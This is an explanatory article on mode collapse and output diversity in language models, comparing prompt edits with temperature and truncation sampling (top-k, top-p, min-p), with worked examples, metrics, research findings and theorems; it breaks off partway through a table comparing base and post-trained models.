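# Prompting for diversity in language model output, compared with changing how the model samples

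## What is output diversity, and where can it be changed?

Output diversity is how much a set of answers to the same request differs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show little of it even when a request leaves the content open. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." A lighthouse appears in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. At least one of eleven words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appears in 88.3%. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Shorter answers also vary little. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city,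 and the vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile".

Researchers call this concentration on one or a few typical answers mode collapse. It is a problem when one person needs many answers, for a brainstorm or a simulated survey, or when many people ask for the same thing and each treats the result as their own. It isn't a problem for someone who reads only one lighthouse story.

### How a model produces text

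A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt x, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A random draw picks one token, the model adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y with n tokens is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

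The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early choice affects the rest of the text. For example, once the model has written "lighthouse", "keeper" becomes a likely continuation.

The standard control over the draw is the temperature, a number T that divides the scores before they become probabilities. If token v has score s(v), its probability is

q(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T), with the sum running over all tokens u.

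If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at about 51%, 31% and 19%. Lowering T to 0.5 makes them less even, at about 87%, 12% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%.

A user who cannot retrain the model can change either the text x or the rule for drawing tokens. A prompt edit is any change to x, and it alters the probabilities the model assigns, potentially at every step of the answer. Sampling settings change the drawing rule. They include temperature and truncation, which drops unlikely tokens before the draw. Both kinds of change are usually compared with direct sampling, which means sending the same plain prompt repeatedly.

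Any user can edit a prompt, but the provider decides which sampling settings users can change. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, requested temperature 0 from 105 models through the routing service OpenRouter. The spread of answers did not change for 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Kinds of diversity

Answers can differ in wording, in meaning, in the people they represent and in the opinions they express. A set of answers can easily vary in one of these ways but not in another. For example, ten short biographies of invented scientists might have different plots but all be about men, and ten essays on a disputed law might share no sentences but all reach the same conclusion.

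Whether a difference is welcome depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks into four contexts according to what variation does in each:

| Context | Aim | Variation in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic ("madness") | Correct facts and reasoning | Unwanted: it shows up as error |
| Interactional ("magic") | Usefulness and novelty for the user | Wanted: it gives more ideas to choose from |
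| Societal ("sin") | Fair representation | Wanted: its absence erases or stereotypes groups |
| Safety ("heaven") | Robust adherence to rules | Unwanted: it lets harmful answers through |

A brainstorm needs outputs that differ in meaning. Different wording matters to a writer who wants to avoid a monotonous style. Variety in the people represented matters because models tend to default to majority groups when a prompt is underspecified. Variety of opinion matters for a similar reason, as default answers lean towards the values of the United States and other Western countries. For code or a factual question, variation in wording is harmless as long as every version gives the correct result.

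One request can fall into several contexts at once. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain, where the answer should offer a range of treatments but never vary the safe dose. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats homogeneous output as a problem for some tasks but not others.

Dhingra also distinguishes variety between replies from variety within one reply. If a model writes a hundred near-copies of an essay that lays out four positions on a law, there is variety within each reply but almost none between them.

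### How to measure it

Suppose a model names a city eight times: Valparaíso four times, Kyoto twice, Nairobi once and Lima once. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Entropy, a measure of spread over categories, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, which here gives

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

The entropy would be zero if all eight answers agreed, and 2 bits if the four cities were equally frequent. Normalised entropy divides by that maximum, giving 1.75 / 2 = 0.875. The result is high only because the denominator counts just the four cities that appeared. With a list of 64 eligible cities, the maximum is 6 bits and the same answers score 0.29, so a normalised figure means little without its list of categories. Raising 2 to the power H gives an effective number of answers, here about 3.4, which means the answers are as spread out as they would be across 3.4 equally common cities.

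Entropy does not measure whether the right categories are frequent. Measuring that requires a target distribution. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the output and target probabilities. With a target of 25% for each of the four cities, the TV in the example is ½ × (0.25 + 0 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 0.25. A TV of 0 means the distributions match exactly, and 1 means they do not overlap.

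Free text has no ready-made categories, and the choice of diversity measure can reverse a result. Three invented sets of replies to a request for a metaphor about time illustrate this.

| Set | Replies | Unique words ÷ all words | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Time is a river." (three times) | 0.33 | 1 |
| B | "Time is a river." "Hours flow downstream like water." "Every day drifts past on one current." | 1.00 | 1 |
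| C | "Time is a river." "Time is a thief." "Time is a candle." | 0.50 | 3 |

Sets A and B differ in wording but not in meaning. B scores far higher than C on a word count, although only C contains more than one idea.

The ratio in the third column is Distinct-1, the simplest of the wording measures. Distinct-n is the same ratio for runs of n tokens. Long outputs repeat more tokens and so score lower, which is why *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses an expectation-adjusted version, EAD, that divides by the number of distinct runs expected from random draws. Self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps with all the others, so lower values mean more variety.

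Measuring diversity of meaning requires a second model to judge or measure the differences between answers. A distinct-answer count uses a classifier to label pairs of answers as equivalent or not, groups the equivalent ones and counts the groups. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) divides that count by the number of samples and calls the result the Distinct Score. Such classifiers make mistakes. One that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs in one dataset and 88% in another.

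Embedding distance measures how much answers differ, without requiring a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers are the same. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the measure is the average distance between pairs, usually one minus their cosine similarity. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. The similarities form a matrix, which is divided by the number of answers, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting matrix's eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38. The score would be 2 if their similarity were 0, and 1 if they were identical.

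Gibberish can raise the score on all of these measures. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), a base model, which has learned only to predict text, scored as more diverse than its assistant versions while producing far more invalid output. Quality-gated diversity counts only the answers that pass a quality threshold. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, for instance, divide the effective number of answers among the valid ones by the number of valid answers that exist. Liu and colleagues use a softer version, diversity coverage, which divides the total quality score of the unique answers by the highest total possible for a set of that size.

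### How repetitive are current models?

The best-known evidence that model output lacks diversity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which used embeddings to compare 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching models won't necessarily increase diversity.

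A similarity of 0.8 is high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers to different prompts, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison using pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Much of the similarity measured by the embedding model therefore comes from answering the same prompt. This doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each of 750 time metaphors compared time to, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them.

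Their further objection, that nobody had measured how varied people are on the same prompts, is harder to dismiss. Parikh's census partly addresses it by asking for single words, which can be compared without embeddings. When asked to name a tree, the 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of US undergraduates in a set of published norms named it first. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of human first responses. The students, unlike the models, listed as many examples as they could, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers. A gap that large is difficult to attribute to procedure alone, but how models and people compare on stories and essays remains an open question.

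### What post-training does

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, typically by fine-tuning it on example answers, then optimising it on pairs of better and worse answers, then applying reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through these stages on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. Variety of wording did not fall with it. In story writing, one version's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, much like moving from set C to set B.

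Some of the loss in diversity is good because it comes from removing wrong answers. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding benchmark, but 83% remained on an instruction-following test.

Studies disagree about which training stage causes the loss of diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that places the collapse at preference optimisation, and a theory that traces it to a bias towards typical text. Parikh found the largest drop at fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, entropy per category fell from 3.19 bits to 1.35 at that stage, then only to 1.09 by the end of training. Karouzos and colleagues found that the training data matters. One Olmo version lost most of its variety at fine-tuning, while another lost a further large share at preference optimisation.

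Post-training probably doesn't create all of the sameness it exposes. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, induced a similar collapse in base models by prompting alone, and argue that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a sameness already learned from the pretraining text. Parikh's data mostly support this. In 56% to 68% of categories, the base models already ranked the answer that came top after fine-tuning first among about six leading candidates, compared with 17% expected by chance. One exception was "serendipity", which the 32-billion-parameter base model never produced in 199 tries when asked to pick any word, but which was the top answer after fine-tuning.

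Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone. However, they tested switching off the models' written reasoning, which recovered no variety, rather than rewording the request. Rewording can help only if the model can still produce the rarer answers. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems for *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, and their results suggest that models can still produce many of them. All 16 models used "light" in more than 40% of poems, but each also rhymed at least 3,794 different words across its output.

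A prompt can elicit rarer answers while most of the replies still concentrate on a few of them. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" instead of a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the replies.

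## How much variety can sampling settings recover?

A user can also change how the software samples tokens without changing the prompt. Raising the temperature makes all rare tokens more likely, including ones that would ruin the sentence. Most software therefore pairs temperature with truncation.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran compared model-written book reviews and code with human-written examples in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), and found that the models' output was much less varied. Even extreme temperature settings did little to increase the variety. Since then, some researchers have looked for better truncation rules, and others have tried to explain why the existing ones recover so little.

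### How truncation works

Top-k, the simplest rule, keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

Suppose a story has reached "From the tower, the keeper saw a". The second column below gives invented probabilities for the next token, and the remaining columns show the probabilities after each rule removes tokens and rescales the rest to sum to 100%.

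| Next token | Model | Top-k (k = 3) | Top-p (p = 0.9) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 40% | 53% | 43% | 41% |
| light | 20% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| storm | 15% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| boat | 10% | – | 11% | 10% |
| whale | 7% | – | 8% | 7% |
| of | 5% | – | – | 5% |
| ghost | 2% | – | – | – |
| kite | 1% | – | – | – |

Top-k keeps the first three tokens. Top-p adds up the probabilities in order, giving 40%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 92%, and stops at "whale", where the total passes 90%. Min-p sets a threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability, which is 4%, and keeps the six tokens above it. One of them is "of", which makes no sense after "saw a".

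Min-p becomes stricter when the model is confident. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three of them. The min-p threshold rises to 8%, so min-p keeps only the first token.

The order in which the software applies temperature and min-p also matters. If it first applies a temperature of 2 to the keeper example, the probabilities flatten to about 25%, 18%, 15%, 13%, 11%, 9%, 6% and 4%. The min-p threshold falls to 2.5%, so all eight tokens remain. If it applies min-p first, only six remain, however high the temperature.

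If the sampler applies temperature first, min-p at 0.1 keeps every token whose original probability is at least 0.1^T times the top token's, which is a tenth at T = 1, a hundredth at T = 2 and a thousandth at T = 3. Min-p loosens as the temperature rises, though usually less than top-p does. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows, where the model assigns the next word, "light", a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, that falls to 34.4%, and top-p still admits "water", "a" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

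### Does min-p work better?

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, and the machine learning conference ICLR selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the small model Mistral 7B solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.7, however, it solved 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with top-p. Most of min-p's advantage came at temperatures where its own accuracy had fallen by about half.

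Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claim. In the original human study, 54 people rated sets of three stories for quality and diversity. The original paper left out the scores for sampling without truncation, which were a third of the total. It also pooled all the conditions into one test, including some with top-p at 0.1, a setting that leaves very little choice of token. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity settings. Min-p scored significantly higher in five of them, but in only one after correcting for the number of tests.

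They also tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and a post-trained version, with 31 temperatures and six thresholds for each truncation rule. When every rule was tuned equally, min-p was not consistently more accurate. In a blog post on the work, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and that top-p did better for the other three. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p did better for two models.

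Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in response. They had found that their software applied the temperature after truncation, which muted the differences between the rules, so they ran a second human study with the order reversed. At a temperature of 3, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 out of 10 for quality and top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2. But min-p scored 7.6 at a temperature of 1, so readers still preferred the ordinary setting. With a looser threshold of 0.05, min-p scored only 1.3 at a temperature of 3, where that threshold admits tokens up to 8,000 times less likely than the top one.

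The diversity scores from the second study are less useful. Nguyen and colleagues report 7.80 for min-p at a temperature of 2, the highest in the study, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate 5.80 from the same data. In any case, readers saw only one story per setting, so their scores cannot measure how much repeated answers differ.

The reanalysis is not conclusive, because its GSM8K runs measured accuracy but not diversity. Nguyen and colleagues measured both on GSM8K, counting diversity only among correct answers, and found that min-p gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than top-p, but they tested only one small model. The evidence that min-p adds variety at ordinary temperatures remains weak.

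### Valid tokens are scattered through the ranking

Top-k, top-p and min-p all keep the highest-ranked tokens and differ only in where they set the cutoff. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether any cutoff could work well. They count a token as valid if at least one acceptable answer continues from it, and they say a model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one. The model fails this test in the keeper example because it ranks "of" above "ghost" and "kite", so any cutoff low enough to keep "ghost" also keeps "of".

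To label real tokens, the study forced a model to continue from a chosen token and finish the answer by always taking the most likely next token. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then graded the result for grammar, meaning and overall quality, with 9 out of 10 as the threshold for a valid token.

When one story began with "In", the token ranked 201st led to a story about "Obsidian City", which scored 10. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. Good openings also appeared much further down, including "In Eco-Station 42" at position 10,002 and "In Darth Vader's castle" at position 35,007. A cutoff low enough to include them would also admit a great many broken sentences.

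Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a cutoff by its precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. Suppose each of the seven valid tokens in the keeper example leads to the same number of valid stories. Top-p keeps five of them and no invalid ones, so it has 100% precision and 71% recall. Keeping all eight tokens raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 88%.

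The study measured this trade-off between precision and recall over three consecutive steps, on requests for stories, jokes, poems and similar items. Even the best possible cutoff gave up some precision or recall, and the trade-off worsened from the first step to the third. The study covers 14 models. In a comparison of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the larger ones did only slightly better on average. At a precision of 80%, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

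The grading model's labels matched human judgements on 81 of 100 outputs, and random labelling errors would make even a perfect ranking look mixed. But the broken and successful openings above, along with a further experiment using an "oracle" filter, suggest that much of the mixing is real. This filter keeps only tokens already labelled valid, whatever their rank. Banayeeanzade and colleagues applied it to the first two tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest normally. They compared it with the standard rules, each tuned to maximise diversity while keeping at least 80% of answers valid.

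| Method | Embedding diversity (higher = more varied meaning) | Self-BLEU (lower = more varied wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No filter | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Top-k did best among the standard rules, and adding top-p to temperature brought no improvement. The differences are modest compared with the spread around each average, which is 0.11 to 0.15 for embedding diversity. The oracle's lead could come from correcting the ranking, from evening out the probabilities, or both, because it drew its first token uniformly from about 1,000 valid ones. Still, changing just two tokens made whole answers more varied, so the model could write valid alternatives that the standard rules seldom reached.

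### Small losses multiply

A cutoff that loses a little at each step can lose almost everything over a long answer. Let α_t be the average precision at step t among answers that are still valid, and β_t the average recall among valid answers that the cutoff has not yet excluded. For answers of d tokens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that

probability of a valid answer = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_d

share of valid answers still reachable = β₁ × β₂ × … × β_d

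Now suppose that m of the steps are hard, meaning that high precision there always costs recall. Formally, whenever the precision loss −ln α_t is at most η, the recall loss −ln β_t is at least ρ. Their first theorem states that any cutoff rule whose answers are valid with probability at least 1 − δ must satisfy

reachable share ≤ exp(−ρ × [m − ln(1/(1 − δ))/η])

whenever the square bracket is positive. The proof works like a budget. The validity requirement allows a total precision loss of ln(1/(1 − δ)). A hard step can avoid the recall loss only by spending more than η of that budget, so only a limited number of steps can avoid it.

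For example, if there are 20 hard steps and 80% of answers must be valid, the budget is 0.22. If avoiding the recall loss at a step uses more than 0.05 of that budget, it can be avoided at four steps at most. If each of the other 16 steps halves the number of valid answers the model can reach, at most one in 65,536 remains reachable.

The theorem assumes that the sampler draws with equal probability from all the tokens it keeps. Real samplers favour the more likely tokens, so they can keep a long tail that includes invalid tokens and still produce mostly valid answers, but they then rarely draw the valid tokens in that tail either. The measurements cover only three steps at a time, so the number of hard steps in a full story is also unclear.

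### Probability is concentrated on a few valid tokens

Even a perfect ranking would not guarantee variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that a model has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. If a request has ten one-token answers, each should get 10%. In the models they examined, probability instead falls steeply over the first few tokens and then levels off into a long tail of valid and invalid tokens. A higher temperature moves probability into the tail, but much of it goes to invalid tokens.

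Their second theorem isolates the effect of the steep fall. It makes four assumptions:

- All valid answers have the same length.
- The number of valid next tokens depends only on the position in the answer.
- The valid tokens occupy the top ranks, so the ranking is perfect.
- At each step, every token's probability is a fixed fraction q of the one ranked above it. The fraction is q = exp(−λ/T), where λ measures how steep the fall is and T is the temperature.

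Let Div be the effective number of valid answers divided by the number that exist, and let m be the number of positions with at least two valid tokens. If answers are valid with probability at least 1 − ε, then

Div ≤ exp(−m × c(ε))

Here c(ε) is a positive number that approaches ln 2 as ε approaches zero. Under a very strict validity requirement, the upper limit on diversity therefore roughly halves with each position that offers a choice.

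A request for random digits shows why. Ten tokens are valid at each step, and the probability of drawing one of them is 1 − q¹⁰. This probability reaches 99% only if q is at most 0.63, which makes the top-ranked digit at least 63 times as likely as the tenth. The effective number of digits is then at most 5.6 out of 10, and for a sequence of three digits Div is at most 0.56³, or about 18%. Raising the temperature further increases q and makes the digits more equally likely, but the probability of drawing a valid token falls below 99%.

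Real distributions do not follow this pattern exactly, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat it as an approximation. They tested the prediction on requests for random sequences of digits, where they could calculate the probability of every valid answer. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the trade-off between validity and diversity became sharper as the sequences grew from two digits to four.

Another test helps distinguish bad ranking from a badly placed cutoff. Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a cutoff rule the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state, this rule could reach full validity and full diversity at the same time. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, but the standard rules had put the cutoff in the wrong place. When they asked models for digits with a limit on their sum, the same rule fell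 short because invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

### What better cutoffs can and cannot do

Better cutoffs might still help somewhat with requests like the one for a US state. The rule in *Min-k Sampling* cuts at a sharp drop in the sorted scores, so the temperature does not affect which tokens are kept. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) describes a version of top-k that estimates how often tokens of a given rank and confidence are correct, and cuts where the estimate falls too low. Both methods may choose a better cutoff, but neither can keep "ghost" while dropping "of".

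For open-ended text, where valid and invalid tokens are mixed, the first theorem applies to every rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens, even one that adjusts the cutoff at each step. It does not apply to methods that determine validity by something other than rank. Neither theorem limits what could be achieved with different probabilities, whether from a second model or a different prompt.

### Choosing where to allow variety

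High temperatures do the most damage at steps where only one token is right. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a maths problem about the price of football gear. After "So the cleats cost", the model reaches the correct total if it writes "20" and a wrong one if it writes "30". Elsewhere in the solution, a different word may not affect the answer.

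Their method, selective sampling, predicts which steps are risky. They define the sampling risk of a partial answer x as

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

R(x) is 1 if the model reaches the correct answer from x by always taking the most likely token, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the model first draws a random token v and then always takes the most likely token. The risk is therefore high if the most likely token leads to the correct answer and most of the alternatives do not.

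Calculating this risk during normal use would be too slow and would require knowing the correct answer, so Troshin and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal activations. At risky steps the software takes the most likely token, and at other steps it samples with a chosen temperature and min-p.

The experiment tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of maths problems, drawing 25 answers per problem at a range of temperatures. It compared methods across temperatures by plotting accuracy against diversity and measuring the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better combination of the two.

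| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Top-k | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Selective sampling gave the best combination on all three sets, with most of its advantage at higher temperatures. Top-k again did about as well as min-p. Diversity here means varied wording among correct solutions, so the result does not show that the model found more ways to solve a problem. Stories and brainstorms would need a different measure of risk, because they have no single correct answer to check.

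Selective sampling still keeps either the top token or a top portion of the ranking at each step, so the first theorem also applies to it. It does better because it uses the context to decide how strict the cutoff should be.

### Borrowing variety from the base model

Another option is to change the probabilities with a second model. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) first measured how much diversity five small models lose in post-training. They generated 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts, and every post-trained model was less diverse than its base version. In two Olmo models with published checkpoints from each training stage, preference optimisation caused the largest drop. This supports the disputed view that preference optimisation is the stage responsible for the loss.

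Their method, conformative decoding, uses the base model to guide the post-trained model as it writes, to combine the base model's variety with the post-trained model's ability to follow instructions. Because the base model supplies its own probabilities, this kind of guidance could in principle raise the probability of a valid token that the post-trained model ranks too low, which no cutoff can do. Peeperkorn and colleagues report that the method typically increased diversity while maintaining or improving quality.

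The evidence comes from stories written by models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method requires access to both versions of a model. Selective sampling also requires access to the model's internals, because its classifier reads internal activations, and the classifier must be trained separately for each model. People who run open models themselves can use either method. People who use Claude or GPT through a chat window or a standard API can't access the base model or the activations, but they can still edit the prompt.

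## Why do a prompt edit and a temperature change act differently?

Changing the temperature rescales the probabilities a model assigns after a given prompt, while editing the prompt makes the model assign new ones. The difference matters most when, under the original prompt, the model gives the answers a user wants very low probability or favours the wrong answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, A with a 90% probability and B with 10%. Their scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Doubling the temperature halves that difference to 1.1, so A becomes three times as likely as B instead of nine times, and the probabilities become 75% and 25%. No temperature can make B more likely than A, because dividing both scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order.

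Now suppose a second prompt, which words the same question differently, gives C with 90% probability and D with 10%. The table compares raising the temperature on the first prompt with alternating between the two prompts. Entropy is in nats, which use the natural logarithm instead of log₂, so one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, T = 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
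| First prompt, T = 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.56 |
| First prompt, T → ∞ | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Both prompts in turn, T = 1 | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | 1.02 |

Alternating the prompts adds more entropy than any temperature could, and it is the only method that reaches C and D.

A real model would give C and D a tiny probability after the first prompt, rather than zero. Doubling the temperature would raise a probability of one in a million to about one in 1,300, whether the token is C, D or nonsensical.

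### Splitting the entropy in two

The same reasoning works for any set of prompts. Let X be the request, Y the answer, and Z the part of the prompt that varies from call to call, such as the language or the phrasing. The pooled answers follow the average of the distributions for the different versions of the prompt:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z), with the sum running over all versions z.

The entropy of the pool is the average of −ln p(y | x). For an answer y that came from version z, this quantity splits into two parts:

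−ln p(y | x) = ln [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)] − ln p(y | x, z)

Averaging both sides over all the versions and their answers gives

H(Y|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + H(Y|X,Z)

The last term is the average entropy of the answers to a single version of the prompt. The mutual information, I(Y;Z|X), measures how much the answers depend on which version the model received. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (Zhang, Xin and Zhong, 2026) uses this decomposition to compare ways of making output more diverse, and derives from it a score for how much of the variation in Z carries over to the answers.

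In the worked example, 0.69 of the 1.02 nats of output entropy come from switching prompts, and 0.33 come from sampling within each prompt. With one fixed prompt, the mutual information between prompt and output is zero, so temperature can only change the entropy from sampling within that prompt.

Mutual information is never negative, and with k equally frequent versions of a prompt it is at most ln k, so using two prompts can add at most 0.69 nats of entropy. The example reaches that limit because the two prompts have no answers in common. If the second prompt had instead produced A 70% of the time and B 30%, the pool would be 80% A and 20% B, with an entropy of 0.50 nats, of which only 0.03 would come from switching prompts.

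A set of edited prompts can also produce less varied answers than the original if each version allows less variety. Zhang and colleagues compared a plain request with the same request plus a short outline of the answer. Repeating one outline produced lower entropy than the plain request, while varying the outline produced higher entropy. Reusing one improved prompt for every call may therefore make the answers more alike.

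The balance between the two terms depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) sent 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the replies' originality, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas in a reply, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. The prompts did not ask for more or fewer ideas, so their small effect on the number is unsurprising. These figures describe variation in the replies' scores, which is similar to the entropy of the ideas but not the same measure.

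### One answer instead of a mixture

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) directly compares prompt edits and temperature changes in silicon sampling. This method uses language models in place of survey respondents and treats each reply as a random draw from a population's answers.

The first experiments tested whether a model could follow a distribution stated in the prompt. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o at temperature 1, with 200 separate calls per condition.

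| Requested percentages | Returned percentages (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 100 / 0 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 98 / 2 / 1 |
| 50 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 10 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

The percentages in the prompt determined which answer appeared, but did not produce a mixture of answers. When Jang and colleagues changed the request from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, the answer switched from A in all 200 calls to B in all 200.

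A higher temperature could not fix this because the model's scores for A and B were too far apart. For the 70/30 request, A scored 14.75 nats above B, which made A about 2.5 million times as likely. A 70/30 split requires a gap of only ln(70/30), or about 0.85 nats. Shrinking the gap to that size takes a temperature of 14.75 / 0.85, or about 17.

The API's maximum temperature is 2, and at that setting B would appear about once in 1,600 replies. A temperature of 17 would also ruin the output, because a token scoring 30 nats below A would be about a sixth as likely as A.

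No single temperature would suit every request either. The gap was 3.75 nats for the 50/30/20 split, which requires a temperature of about 7, and more than 16 nats for the five-way split, which requires at least 56.

Sometimes a model is wrong about which answers are more likely than others. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 68%. No temperature can make heads the less likely result. Across 100 more complex distributions, they used the correct probabilities to choose the best temperature for each one, but this removed only 19% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance.

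Raising the temperature did not solve the problem in other tests either. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked for random numbers at temperatures as high as 10. The results still failed statistical tests, and many replies broke the requested format. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed on all 15. For a 70/30 split, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 brought GPT-4o somewhat closer to the target but made no difference to Gemma 3.

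The size of the problem varies between models. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave the more common answer to the 70/30 request 77% of the time, close to the correct 70%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all of them. GPT-5.4's most frequent answer, 73, made up only 11%. The arithmetic for GPT-4o therefore does not apply to every current model.

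### The role of post-training

Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. They gave the base models three worked examples because they do not reliably follow instructions. The table shows the average TV from the requested distribution across five tasks.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
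| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

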